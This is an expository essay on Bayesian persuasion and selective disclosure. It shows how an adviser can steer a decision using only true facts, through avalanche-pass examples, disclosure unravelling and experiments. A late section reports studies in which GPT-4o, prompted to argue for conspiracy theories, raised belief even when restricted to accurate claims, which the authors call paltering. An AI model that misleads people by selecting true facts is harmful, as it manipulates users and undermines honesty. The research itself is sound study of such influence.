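# How an adviser who knows the outcome can steer a person's decision by choosing what to tell them

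## What the adviser knows and what it means to control a choice

People facing a hard decision often turn to someone who knows more about the outcome, such as a doctor, a lawyer, a mountain guide or a salesman. The adviser can often settle the decision by choosing what to tell them, even if everything the adviser says is true. Economists have built models of this influence since the 1970s and 1980s. They usually call the adviser the "sender" or "expert" and the person deciding the "receiver". Decision theorists approached the subject by asking what a piece of information is worth to someone with a choice to make. Theologians had an older question with the same structure, which was how a God who leaves people free could still plan what they do.

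An adviser steers a decision when he gets the person to make the choice he prefers by selecting which messages to send, without changing the options or their results.

### A traveller at a mountain pass

In the standard model, a decision-maker chooses from a list of options without knowing the state, a fact that is already settled. The result depends on both the option she chooses and the true state. She starts with a probability for each possible state, called her prior. The adviser then sends a message, and she revises her probabilities and takes the option that now looks best.

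Take a traveller deciding whether to cross a mountain pass on a day when the chance of an avalanche is 0.3. Her payoffs are these:

| | No avalanche (0.7) | Avalanche (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | +1 | −1 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 |

If she puts the probability of an avalanche at *p*, the expected value of crossing is (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*. This is positive when *p* is below one half, so she crosses. At exactly one half she is indifferent, and by convention she stays. With no adviser, she puts *p* at 0.3, so she crosses, with an expected value of 0.4.

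The probabilities match those in the courtroom example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which opened the modern literature. In that example, a judge starts with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty and convicts once it reaches one half. Kamenica and Gentzkow also break ties in the sender's favour, as the traveller's convention does when the adviser wants her at home.

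She updates her beliefs after a message using Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply with odds. Odds are the ratio of one state's probability to the other's, so probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 give odds of 3:7. According to the Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Updating odds*, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the message if an avalanche is coming, divided by the probability of getting it if none is. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

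Suppose cracks open in the snow above the pass on 80 per cent of avalanche days and 20 per cent of safe days. A report of cracks is then four times as likely on an avalanche day as on a safe one. It raises the odds of an avalanche from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of 12/19 or about 0.63, and she stays home. A report of unbroken snow is a quarter as likely on an avalanche day as on a safe one, so it lowers the odds to 3:28, a probability of about 0.10, and she crosses. To keep her at home, a message must raise the odds to at least 1:1, so it must be at least 7/3 times as likely on an avalanche day as on a safe one. A sign that is only twice as likely raises the odds to 6:7, a probability of about 0.46, so she still crosses, though more worried than before.

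### What information is worth to her

If an adviser always tells her whether the avalanche is coming, she crosses on seven days in ten and gets 1, and stays on the other three and gets 0. Her expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The value of the information is this increase of 0.3. Where attitudes to risk matter, analysts have measured the value of information either as the increase in expected utility or as the most the person should pay for it, according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*. The traveller's payoffs are already utilities, so the increase is the natural measure for her.

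Imperfect information is worth less. If she hears only about the cracks, she crosses on the days without them. Days without cracks when the pass is safe make up 0.56 of all days, and days without cracks when it is unsafe make up 0.06, so she expects 0.5 and the report is worth 0.1. If the cracks instead appeared on 40 per cent of avalanche days and 20 per cent of safe ones, she would cross whichever report she got. The report would then be worth nothing to her, although it would still change her beliefs.

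The value of information can depend greatly on what it is about. In papers reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), Ronald Howard analyzed a firm bidding for a contract while unsure of its own costs and the lowest rival bid. Given what it knows, the firm expects a profit of 27/96. A clairvoyant who revealed its costs would add 1/96 to the expected profit, while one who revealed the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling it. Howard also allowed for clairvoyants who get things wrong, through "incompetence or mendacity or both".

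Can free information ever make her expect to do worse? Under the usual assumptions it cannot. I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and to a 1931 article by Hosiasson. The proof in Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* comes down to the order of two operations. An uninformed traveller averages over the states first and then picks the best option:

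max{0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1), 0} = 0.4.

An informed one picks the best option in each state and averages afterwards:

0.7 × max{1, 0} + 0.3 × max{−1, 0} = 0.7.

Picking first never gives the lower figure, and it gives a higher one whenever the information might change the choice.

Skyrms's proof requires that the state of the world and the chosen act together determine the consequences. The decision-maker must also be certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and then choose what looks best. Finally, the act of finding out must not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates this last condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who is supposed to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it works.

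The calculation also uses the probability of each report in each state. For a snow test, these probabilities are a property of the test. When a person decides what to report, they depend on his habits and motives, which the traveller may have wrong. Good's theorem still describes what she *expects* to gain given her beliefs about him, but it does not protect her if those beliefs are mistaken.

### Three things "knowing the outcome" can mean

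Say that somebody in the village knows how the traveller's day will turn out. That could describe three quite different people.

One kind of adviser has conditional knowledge, which means he knows what would happen under each option. An example is a guide who has dug into the snow and found that the slope will give way this afternoon. He knows that the avalanche will catch the person he is advising if she crosses, and that she will be fine if she stays home, but he may not know which she will do.

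Another adviser has somehow read tomorrow's newspaper, which reports that she spent the night at home. He knows what she will choose and how it will turn out for her, but not what would have happened to her on the pass. This is forecast knowledge, which is knowledge of what will actually happen, including her own choice.

The third adviser is her brother, who has never looked at the snow. He knows that she will call off the trip if anyone mentions cracks, and that she will go if anyone mentions the group that got across this morning. He has response knowledge, which means he knows what she would choose after each message he could send.

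It is easy to slide between the guide and the newspaper reader, because a forecast sometimes contains the conditional facts. In a case from Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge*, someone offers you a bet on a fair coin that costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, and an oracle tells you beforehand that the coin will land tails. Your betting has no effect on the coin, so this news about the future also tells you what betting would do: lose you $50. Had the oracle said only that you were going to refuse the bet, you would have learned nothing about the coin. (Gallow reserves the word "foreknowledge" for beliefs that the future events themselves cause, which raises puzzles of its own. Forecast knowledge is broader and includes ordinary good prediction.)

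An adviser can't steer a person's decision with only a forecast of what she will do. If he knows that she will spend tonight at home, that outcome already reflects the effect of whatever he will say to her this morning. He can't infer from it what she would do if he said something else, so it gives him no reason to choose one message over another.

Theologians made this point long ago. A text on the doctrine of creation from Reasonable Faith, a Christian apologetics organisation, argues that simple foreknowledge gives God no basis for planning a world of free creatures, because planning requires knowing what *would* happen under given circumstances. The Jesuits of the sixteenth century attributed this knowledge to God. According to *Middle knowledge and the problem of evil* (Adams, 1977), the Dominicans seemed to believe that God governs history by causing human actions, while the Jesuits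 held that He causes circumstances in which He knows people will freely act as He plans. The Jesuit Luis de Molina worked out this view in detail. The knowledge it requires came to be called "middle knowledge", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* distinguishes from both God's knowledge of necessary truths and His knowledge of what He intends to do.

Critics have long doubted that there are facts about what a free person would do in a situation that never arises. If nothing determines the person's choice, it is hard to see what could make one answer true. The economists' model avoids this problem because its decision-maker, the receiver, has no such freedom. She applies Bayes' rule and takes the best option, behaviour that Kamenica (2019) calls "mechanical" in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*. Anyone who knows her prior, her payoffs and how she interprets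 the message can work out her response.

That is a lot to know about a person, and small errors matter. A traveller who starts at 0.3 still crosses after seeing the sign with a ratio of 2. One who starts at 0.4 has odds of 2:3, which the same sign raises to 4:3, or a probability of about 0.57, so she stays home.

The knowledge an adviser needs depends on what he wants. A friend who wants the traveler to cross exactly when it is safe needs only conditional knowledge and the assurance that she will believe him. An innkeeper with an empty room wants her to stay whatever the snow conditions, so he relies almost entirely on response knowledge. The snow matters to him only because it limits which true things he can tell her. An enemy who wants her on the pass when the avalanche comes needs both kinds of knowledge.

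The innkeeper could steer the decision even without private knowledge of the state. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender starts with the same prior as the receiver and gets his influence by choosing what to investigate, under a disclosure rule fixed in advance.

### When influence amounts to control

An adviser controls a choice when, for each option, he could send a message that would lead the person to take it. In symbols, let *M* be the set of messages he could send today and *c*(*m*) the option she would take after message *m*. He controls her choice if for every option *a* there is some *m* in *M* with *c*(*m*) = *a*. The definition concerns what he could bring about, so a kind adviser may have complete control even if he uses it only to keep her safe.

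The adviser's control depends on which messages are available to him. If he can say anything and she believes it, he can easily control her choice by announcing an avalanche or an all-clear as he pleases. But he is then free to lie, and a traveller who knew this would have little reason to listen. The harder and more interesting case limits *M* to true messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow go further and require the sender to report honestly whatever he finds in his investigation. They also forbid him to make payments or change the receiver's payoffs in any way.

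That second restriction separates steering from most other ways of getting people to do things. The three ways Kamenica identifies are changing people's incentives, improving the means at their disposal, and giving them information. A toll of 0.5 on the pass would keep the traveller at home, since crossing would then be worth −0.1 to her. A better rescue beacon might lead her to cross on a day when she would otherwise have stayed home. Neither would change her estimate of the avalanche risk. Some advice does not work through belief either. For example, drivers can be taught to open the car door with the far hand, so that they have to turn and see any cyclist coming. Kamenica counts this as an improvement in technology.

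Kamenica classes threats of violence as incentives, alongside payments. That seems right as mechanics, though it hides a moral difference. In one of his own papers in Howard and Matheson's collection, Howard treats the robber's "your money or your life" as coercion even though the victim can avoid the violence by paying. The victim makes a sensible choice, but it is coerced because the robber himself attached the bad result to one of the options. The innkeeper, by contrast, did not create the danger of an avalanche. Gallow warns decision-makers against confusing control over what to believe with control over what is the case. The warning also applies to advisers, since an innkeeper who may control the traveller's belief still has no control over the avalanche.

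Control also requires more than influence. Suppose the innkeeper knows two facts one morning: the snow has cracks (ratio 4), and a party crossed safely at dawn, which happens half as often on avalanche days as on safe ones (ratio 1/2). Assume that the two facts are independent given the state, so their ratios multiply, and that the person being advised takes what she hears at face value.

| What he tells her | Her probability of an avalanche | Her choice |
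|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | Cross |
| The party only | 0.18 | Cross |
| Both facts | 0.46 | Cross |
| The cracks only | 0.63 | Stay home |

The adviser has control because, for each option, he has a message that would lead her to choose it. Without his knowledge of the cracks, he would have only influence. He could make her more cheerful about the crossing, but she would cross whatever he said.

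The fully honest adviser has no control by this definition, although what he tells her determines what she does every day. He has only one message he can send on an avalanche morning and only one on a safe morning, so the snow determines her choice through his message.

Information also cannot lead a person who chooses by expected payoff to take an option that is not best at any belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow exclude such options by assuming that every action in their model is best at some belief. Suppose the traveller could also walk halfway up and turn back, for a payoff of −0.5 in either state. Staying home is better whatever probability she assigns to each state, so no message could lead her to choose the half walk. An adviser who wanted her to choose it would have to change her payoffs or force her.

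The innkeeper's control is fragile in a different way. It depends on the woman he advises staying at 0.30 when he says nothing (the first row of the table), and on her hearing about the cracks without wondering what else he saw that morning (the last row).

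## Selecting true facts, and what silence tells a sceptical listener

The innkeeper now has more reports to choose from, because by breakfast ten people have come down from the pass and told him how the slope looked. Five thought it dangerous and five thought it safe, and he will repeat only what they told him. Each person has a two-in-three chance of reporting danger on an avalanche day and a one-in-three chance on a safe day, so each danger report doubles the odds of an avalanche and each safety report halves them. As before, the reports are independent given the state, and the traveller is trusting, meaning she takes what she hears at face value.

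Only the difference between the two counts matters to her. After *d* danger reports and *s* safety reports, her odds of an avalanche are

(3/7) × 2^(*d* − *s*).

| What he repeats | Her probability of an avalanche | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| All ten reports | 0.30 | Cross |
| Two safety reports | 0.10 | Cross |
| One danger report | 0.46 | Cross |
| Two danger reports | 0.63 | Stay home |
| Five danger and three safety reports | 0.63 | Stay home |
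| Five danger reports | 0.93 | Stay home |

If he tells her all ten reports, they cancel out and her view of the danger doesn't change. He can keep her at home by telling her just two danger reports, or by telling her five danger reports and three safety ones. The longer list includes eight of the ten reports he heard, so she would probably think him thorough. He has 1,024 possible selections, including saying nothing. She stays at home after 176 of them and crosses the pass after the rest.

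An adviser can check in advance whether he controls a trusting person's choice between two options like these. He alarms her most by telling her all the facts with a likelihood ratio above 1 and no others, and reassures her most by telling her all the facts with a ratio below 1 and no others. He controls her choice if the alarming selection brings her odds to at least 1:1 and the reassuring one leaves them below 1:1.

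The innkeeper meets this condition on any morning when he has heard at least two reports of danger, since she crosses anyway if he says nothing. If he hears ten reports in all, at least two warn of danger on almost every avalanche day and on about 90 per cent of safe days. If he hears only three, the figure for safe days falls to 26 per cent. The more reports he hears, the more often he can get her to stay by telling her only true things.

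Her expected payoff would be 0.58 if she heard all ten reports every day, and 0.40 if she had no adviser. If the innkeeper mentions two danger reports whenever he has them, she averages about 0.07, because she hardly ever crosses. Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because she treats the two reports as if chance had picked them.

The innkeeper uses response knowledge to choose which reports to pass on. One danger report is enough for a traveller who starts at 0.4. Another might start at 0.3 and discount what strangers say, so that each danger report multiplies her odds by only 1.5. Two reports would bring her to 0.49 and she would cross, so he needs three. If he knows nothing about the traveller, he can pass on all five danger reports, which would keep home anyone who gives each report its full weight and starts above about 0.03. Knowing more about her lets him use fewer reports, or include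 some safety reports to look balanced.

### A listener who asks why she was told

A sceptical traveller hears the same two danger reports and also asks why the adviser picked them. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, call the two kinds of listener "naive" and "sophisticated". A naive listener works out the probability of each state given the facts shown, while a sophisticated one also takes into account that the adviser's way of selecting led him to show those facts.

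Suppose the traveller knows that the innkeeper hears ten reports every morning and mentions two danger reports whenever he has at least two. He can do this on almost all avalanche days and on 90 per cent of safe ones, so she is only about 1.12 times as likely to hear two danger reports from him on an avalanche day as on a safe one. Hearing them raises her probability of an avalanche from 0.30 to 0.32, and she crosses. The same two reports would have raised a trusting traveller's probability to 0.63.

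She can also adopt a stricter rule and assume that every report he leaves out is a safety report. Then she stays home only if he repeats at least six danger reports, since six against four is the smallest majority that raises her estimate of the chance of danger above one half. He can do that only on mornings when six or more of the ten reports point to danger. She now makes the same choices she would have made after reading all ten reports herself, and he can't keep her at home on a morning with five of each.

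Scepticism also matters when the adviser is on the traveller's side. A friend who may show her only one page of a long bulletin could agree with her to show the page about wind on safe days and the page about birds on dangerous ones. She can then work out from his choice of page whether the day is safe, but a listener who takes the page at face value learns only about wind or birds. Guo and Spiess prove more generally that the best selection for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily badly when naive ones receive it. That selection is also computationally intractable to find in general, whereas the best selection for naive readers is tractable if the number of facts the adviser can show has a fixed limit.

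They also find that a well-meaning adviser should sometimes hold true facts back. In a simulation using survey data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis–St. Paul, choosing up to ten features to show for each home separately cut the reader's error by more than half compared with showing the same features every time. It also beat showing all 43 features, because extra features can mislead a reader who has an imperfect picture of how they go together. The simulation involved no human participants, and they assumed that adviser and reader want the same thing. An innkeeper could give the same reason for leaving things out, and a traveller would have trouble telling whether he meant it.

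### How silence unravels

The traveller's stricter rule is an example of a famous argument about verifiable messages, which an adviser can withhold but not fake. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) each showed that such an adviser may be unable to hide anything. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) sketches the reasoning, starting with the adviser who has the best news and working down.

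Suppose a mule driver sells rides over a mountain pass. The rescue service has given him a certificate with that day's safety grade, from 1 (worst) to 5 (safest), and all five grades are equally likely. He can show the certificate or leave it in his pocket. The safer the traveller thinks the pass is, the more she will pay him, so he wants her estimate of the grade to be as high as possible.

Suppose first that no driver ever shows a certificate. Silence then tells her nothing, and she expects the average grade, which is 3. But a driver with a 5 can do better by showing it, so he does. From then on she knows that a silent driver does not have a 5, and her estimate of his grade falls to 2.5. This gives the driver with a 4 a reason to show his, and the process continues:

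| Grades still hidden | How she reads silence | Best-placed silent driver | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Grade 5 | Shows it |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Grade 4 | Shows it |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Grade 3 | Shows it |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | Grade 2 | Shows it |
| 1 | 1 | Grade 1 | Gains nothing by showing it |

In the end, only the driver with the worst grade stays silent, and she correctly infers his grade from his silence. Economists call this process "unravelling". She learns every grade even though nobody has to disclose anything and every driver would like to seem better than he is.

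The argument depends on several assumptions:

- She knows that he has a certificate.
- He can't forge one.
- Showing it costs him nothing.
- He gains from every rise in her estimate, and she knows this.
- She works out what his silence means.

If he could forge certificates, a grade of 5 would prove nothing, and their exchange would be what economists call "cheap talk", where anyone can say anything. The other assumptions can also fail.

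A driver may keep quiet because showing the certificate takes effort, perhaps a trip to the next village. Suppose the trip is worth making only if it raises her estimate of his grade by more than 1.2, and she takes silence to mean a grade of 1.5. A driver with a 2 would raise her estimate by only 0.5, so he keeps quiet. A driver with a 3 would raise it by 1.5, so he makes the trip. Grades 1 and 2 stay hidden, and her estimate for silent drivers is correct on average.

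Next, suppose she pays a flat fare and rides if she expects a grade above 2.5. The driver no longer cares how safe she thinks the pass is, as long as she rides. If no driver shows his certificate, she expects a 3 and rides with any of them, including those with a 1, so no driver can gain by showing his. But this lasts only while drivers with good grades don't bother to show them. If those with a 4 or a 5 did so out of pride, she would expect a 2 from a silent driver and refuse to ride with him. A driver with a 3 would then have to show his certificate as well.

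The traveller at the pass began in the same position. She crosses if she hears nothing, so an adviser who wants her to cross doesn't need to show her any evidence unless something makes her suspicious of his silence.

### An adviser who may have nothing to show

Dye (1985) dropped the assumption that the adviser always has evidence, and Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the idea further. Without that assumption, an adviser with bad news can pretend to have no news.

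Suppose half of the drivers have no certificate. Out of every ten, five have nothing to show and the other five have one grade each, from 1 to 5. If the drivers with a 1 and a 2 keep quiet, there are seven silent drivers. The five without certificates are on average a 3, so the average over all seven is

(5 × 3 + 1 + 2) / 7 = 18/7, or about 2.57.

A driver with a 2 stays silent because he is better off if she takes him for a 2.57, while a driver with a 3 is better off showing his certificate. Nobody wants to change what he does, so the process stops there, and with these numbers it can't stop anywhere else.

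The traveller has made no mistake. She knows that some silent drivers are hiding something, so she has lowered her estimate for all of them from 3 to 2.57. But she can't tell them apart, so her estimate is too low for the ones who have no certificate and too high for the ones with a 1 or a 2. If she rides whenever she expects more than 2.5, a driver with a 1 controls her choice in the full sense, because she will stay home if he shows his certificate and ride if he says nothing. A driver with a 4 has no such control, because she rides whether he shows his certificate or not.

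Drivers can hide fewer bad grades when fewer of them lack a certificate. If only one driver in ten had no certificate, she would read silence as a grade of about 1.71, and a driver with a 2 would show it. A driver with a 2 stays silent only when more than one driver in six has no certificate. An adviser with bad news therefore benefits from working in a field where people often don't know the answer.

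Being able to hide bad news can nevertheless hurt the adviser. Ben-Porath and colleagues show this with a manager who chooses a project and may later receive proof of how it turned out. One project always yields 4, and the other yields 0 or 6 with equal chances, an average of 3. The manager cares only about what an observer believes the result to be. If the observer expects the safe project and reads silence as 4, the manager gains by secretly switching to the risky one, because he can show a 6 and hide a 0. With a one-half chance of getting proof, he would average 4.5. But the observer foresees the switch and assumes a lower result when the manager is silent, so the manager takes the risky project and averages only 3. He would have done better with no control over what the observer saw. Across all the cases in their model, a manager can lose up to half of his best attainable payoff this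 way.

The traveller could treat each missing report as a safety report only because she knew there were ten. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies the case where the listener doesn't know how many pieces of evidence there are. It finds that the sender's best strategy is close to a simple procedure. He picks a state to claim, which may be better for his case than the true one, and presents a large enough body of evidence in the proportions that state would normally produce. To claim an avalanche day, the innkeeper needs two danger reports for every safety report. If he has five of each, he can repeat four danger reports and two safety reports, which is the average mix for six reports on an avalanche day. A trusting traveller then puts the chance of an avalanche at 0.63 and stays home. A sceptical one can't object to the proportions, so she has to ask why he repeated only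 six reports.

Other models support the same conclusion. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes two earlier results. In Gao (2025), the sender sometimes discloses signals that hurt his case to copy the pattern of another state. In Rappoport (2025), the receiver treats the sender less favourably when she expects him to have more information. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a sender can cut short a run of good and bad signals before showing it. He shows at least the longest stretch with the greatest surplus of good signals over bad, and sometimes shows more, although the extra signals seem to weaken his case. So a few unhelpful facts in an adviser's account are poor evidence that he is telling the listener everything.

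### An adviser whose wishes she doesn't know

Unravelling also requires the traveller to know which way the adviser wants to steer her. Mezzetti (2020), in *Manipulative Disclosure*, examines what happens when she doesn't. In his model, the decision-maker picks a number and wants it to match the true state. The expert knows the state but wants her number to differ from it by some amount, called his bias. He must report a range that contains the true state, but can make it as narrow or wide as he likes.

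Suppose a guide knows the best hour for a traveller to set out, and she knows that he wants her to leave late. A vague report then does him no good. If he tells her that the best hour is between six and ten, she assumes it is six, because he would have told her if it were any later. She takes every range to mean the end he likes least, so she always leaves at the best hour. She doesn't need to know how strong his bias is.

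Now suppose the guide might want her to leave either earlier or later than is best, and she can't tell which. If he says the best hour is "between six and ten", he may know that it is six and want her to leave two hours late, or know that it is ten and want her to leave two hours early. If the two are equally likely, she can do no better than to leave at eight, halfway between, which is when he wants her to leave in either case.

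Mezzetti proves that something like this happens in every equilibrium of the model. When an expert reports a range, the decision-maker has to choose some number inside it. Whichever number she chooses, some experts will know that the state is different but want exactly that choice, and they can all report the same range. Some experts therefore get their favourite outcome, and most of the others move her part of the way towards theirs. Experts gain nothing if they have no bias, or if the state is at the end of the scale and they want her to choose something more extreme.

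Experts therefore benefit from hiding what they want, and a decision-maker should worry less about a strongly biased adviser than about one whose bias she can't identify. Mezzetti's example is a shopper buying a washing machine who doesn't know which brand pays the salesman more. She would learn more from a salesman who openly worked for one manufacturer.

In the model, the choice can take any value, and the guide can be as vague as he likes. A traveller who can only cross or stay gives him less room for compromise, but the same difficulty arises with the ten reports. If she hears two danger reports and doesn't know whether the man at the counter wants her to go or stay, she can't tell which kind of report he is more likely to have omitted.

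### Whether people read silence correctly

All of this assumes that the listener can work out what silence means. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown, unless they got repeated feedback.

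How much each sender withheld depended closely on how he expected receivers to respond, and senders' expectations were accurate on average. They had response knowledge and could use it to judge how much they could get away with hiding. In the five-grade example, suppose every driver has a certificate, but the traveller reads silence as 2.5 when she should read it as 1. Drivers with a 1 or a 2 then keep quiet. Their true average is 1.5, so she overrates them by a full grade on average. The unravelling stops early because she hasn't followed the reasoning to the end.

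Real listeners seem to fall between the trusting and the sceptical traveller. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that the evidence points to too little scepticism rather than a complete failure to think about selection. The effect of repeated feedback suggests that people can learn, but a traveller may cross a pass only once or twice in her life and never find out what the innkeeper left unsaid. A VoxEU column argues that governments should help customers understand what a seller's silence means.

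Another experiment gave advisers a realistic way to say nothing. In *Shooting the Messenger?*, Shalvi, Soraperra and colleagues (2019) divided 322 participants in Lyon into groups of three advisers and four decision-makers. In each of 25 rounds, a decision-maker chose between €9 and €15 for herself. A random draw determined which option cancelled a €15 donation to a charity for very poor families. The adviser knew which option it was four times in five. He could pass this on with a picture and the story of a possible recipient, or send her a picture of a cute animal instead. When he didn't know, she automatically received the animal picture, so she couldn't tell whether he lacked the information or was withholding it. This is close to Dye's situation, except that these advisers earned €10 for each decision-maker matched with them, whatever she chose.

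The adviser's choice of message strongly affected the decision. In the sessions where a computer matched advisers and decision-makers at random, 40 per cent of decision-makers took the €15 after learning that it would cancel the donation, compared with 92 per cent of those who saw an animal picture instead.

Advisers held back good news (that the €15 did no harm) about as often as bad. In the random sessions, they knew good news in 40 per cent of cases and bad news in 41 per cent, and decision-makers received each in about 29 per cent. An animal picture therefore gave almost no information about which option cancelled the donation. A perfectly sceptical decision-maker who saw one would still have put the chance at about one half for each option, and would have had no reason to give up the extra €6 even if she cared a great deal about the charity. So the figures don't support the conclusion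 that decision-makers failed to see through the pictures. An adviser with bad news could steer a decision-maker by sending a picture because other advisers were sending them for no strategic reason.

Shalvi and colleagues expected advisers to hide more bad news when decision-makers could choose whom to listen to, since some decision-makers might prefer not to know. Letting them choose made no detectable difference, but the advisers' own preferences did. Advisers who had earlier given up money for the charity, and had wanted to know the consequences of their own choices, suppressed 20 per cent of the bad news they saw. Those who had taken the money and avoided the information suppressed 54 per cent.

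Some decision-makers preferred not to be informed. Decision-makers overall picked the most informative of their three advisers 45 per cent of the time and the least informative 30 per cent. Those who had earlier both taken the money and avoided information picked the most informative 27 per cent of the time and the least informative 45 per cent. A listener like this won't treat silence with suspicion, even if she can work out what it means, because she wants the adviser to stay silent.

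### Advisers who study their listeners

If selecting facts works because the adviser knows how people will respond to them, an adviser who collects data on people's responses should do better than one who assumes that people are rational. *Strategic Information Disclosure to People with Multiple Alternatives* (Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 713 people and two computer advisers.

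In their main game, a driver had to reach a meeting by one of three roads, which were free or carried a toll of $4 or $8. Traffic on each could be flowing, heavy or jammed. She earned $23 for arriving on time and lost $1 for every minute she was late, and the tolls did not come out of her earnings. A traffic centre knew more about the roads than she did and could send her true but partial information. One version of the centre assumed that drivers would maximise their earnings. The other used a model fitted to the choices of 166 earlier players, who had paid attention to traffic and tolls but almost ignored how long they had until the meeting.

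In the game that compared the two versions, the centre scored a point whenever the driver took the most expensive of the least congested roads. The version that assumed rational drivers got 31.9 per cent of them to do so, and the one fitted to real behaviour got 43.1 per cent. Drivers earned less under the fitted version, averaging $19.00 instead of $21.20.

People were not misreading silence here, because the centre had announced in advance which message it would send in which situation (the next section deals with such rules), and the experimenters worked out for each driver what her message implied about the traffic. They had also told her what the centre wanted. The fitted model added information about her tastes, which differed from those the payoffs gave her reason to have. In a second game, about how many sandwiches to prepare for a conference, people came close to maximising their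 earnings, and the fitted version scored 0.728 against 0.715, which was not a statistically significant difference. Studying people therefore helps an adviser when they depart from maximising their earnings in ways the adviser can predict.

The centre did even better when it had full information about the roads. It already knew from drivers' responses what would influence them, and knowing the state of the roads gave it more true facts to choose from.

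### Chatbots limited to accurate facts

Chatbots built on large language models let researchers study an adviser with far more than ten reports to choose from. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each then talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

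When the ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points. In a further study with 818 people, the researchers told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief rose by 4.55 points. The instruction made little difference when the model argued *against* the theory. Belief still fell by about 11 points, compared with 12.9 before.

Part of the drop came from the 15 per cent or so of conversations in which the model failed to make the case at all, often because it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its earlier effect. So true facts alone can lead people towards a false conclusion, though less effectively than a mixture of true and invented claims.

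Even with the instruction, the fact-checking system rated 5.9 per cent of the claims for the theory as false, down from 22.8 per cent, and a few false claims might have caused much of the rise in belief. But belief still rose by 5.12 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. There were only 94 of these, and the researchers made the comparison after seeing the data, so this is only supporting evidence. Costello and colleagues think the model was "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. A model can do this by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out their context, or putting two true claims side by side so that they seem to imply a third.

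*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study, found that a model told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than one simply told to use information. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, whereas the truth instruction given to GPT-4o lowered it by almost 17. The subject probably matters too. A political question usually has true facts on both sides, like the morning with five reports of each kind, and an adviser who can choose among them has little need to invent any. For most conspiracy theories, there are far fewer helpful true facts to choose from.

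Selective truth is also harder to undo. When GPT-4o had been free to invent evidence, a second conversation that corrected its false claims lowered people's belief by 15.4 points, to slightly below its starting level. If every claim is accurate, there is nothing to correct, so someone, perhaps a rival adviser, has to supply what the adviser left out.

People can also be told what the adviser is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in the United Kingdom with a chatbot instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. One group saw a label saying that the content was AI-generated, and another was told that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion.

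*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings that an AI may present information selectively and emphasise one side of an issue. One version also told people whether the model had instructions to make them agree or disagree. The decision-maker in Mezzetti's model lacks this information. If she knew the direction of the adviser's bias, she could discount a vague report correctly. But she still would not know how many reports he started with, so if he might have had nothing better to show, he could still hide some of the bad ones.

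## Fixing a rule of disclosure in advance

Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that an adviser can steer even a person who knows how he chooses his reports and can discount them accordingly. In their model, the adviser first fixes a rule for which message he will send in each possible state of the world. The decision-maker knows the rule and why he chose it, and she updates her beliefs correctly, but he can still change what she does much of the time. Economists call this "Bayesian persuasion", and they call the adviser's binding himself to the rule "commitment".

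The prosecutor in their courtroom example chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to order, and must report what he finds. The judge, like the traveller, starts with a probability of 0.3, in her case that the defendant is guilty, and changes her decision when it reaches one half. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor's best investigation indicates guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent.

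### A horn that sounds too often

The innkeeper can bind himself in the same way by paying for an avalanche horn. The horn sounds on every avalanche day, and a dial sets the fraction of safe days on which it also sounds. Anyone can read the dial, and nobody can sound the horn by hand. He wants the traveller to stay in the village, so he sets the dial to 3/7.

| Share of all days | Horn sounds | Horn silent |
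|---|---|---|
| Avalanche | 0.3 | 0 |
| No avalanche | 0.3 | 0.4 |

She hears the horn on 60 per cent of days, and half of those are avalanche days. So when she hears it, she puts the probability of an avalanche at exactly one half, and she stays. When the horn is silent, she knows the pass is safe, and she crosses.

He sets the dial to 3/7 because a message keeps her at home only if its likelihood ratio is at least 7/3. A horn that always sounds on avalanche days reaches that ratio only if it sounds on no more than 3/7 of safe days. If he set the dial to one half, the horn would raise her probability of an avalanche to only 0.46, so she would cross every day and he would have no influence. He also gains nothing by silencing the horn on some avalanche days, because sounding it on those days keeps her at home more often and makes the horn more believable.

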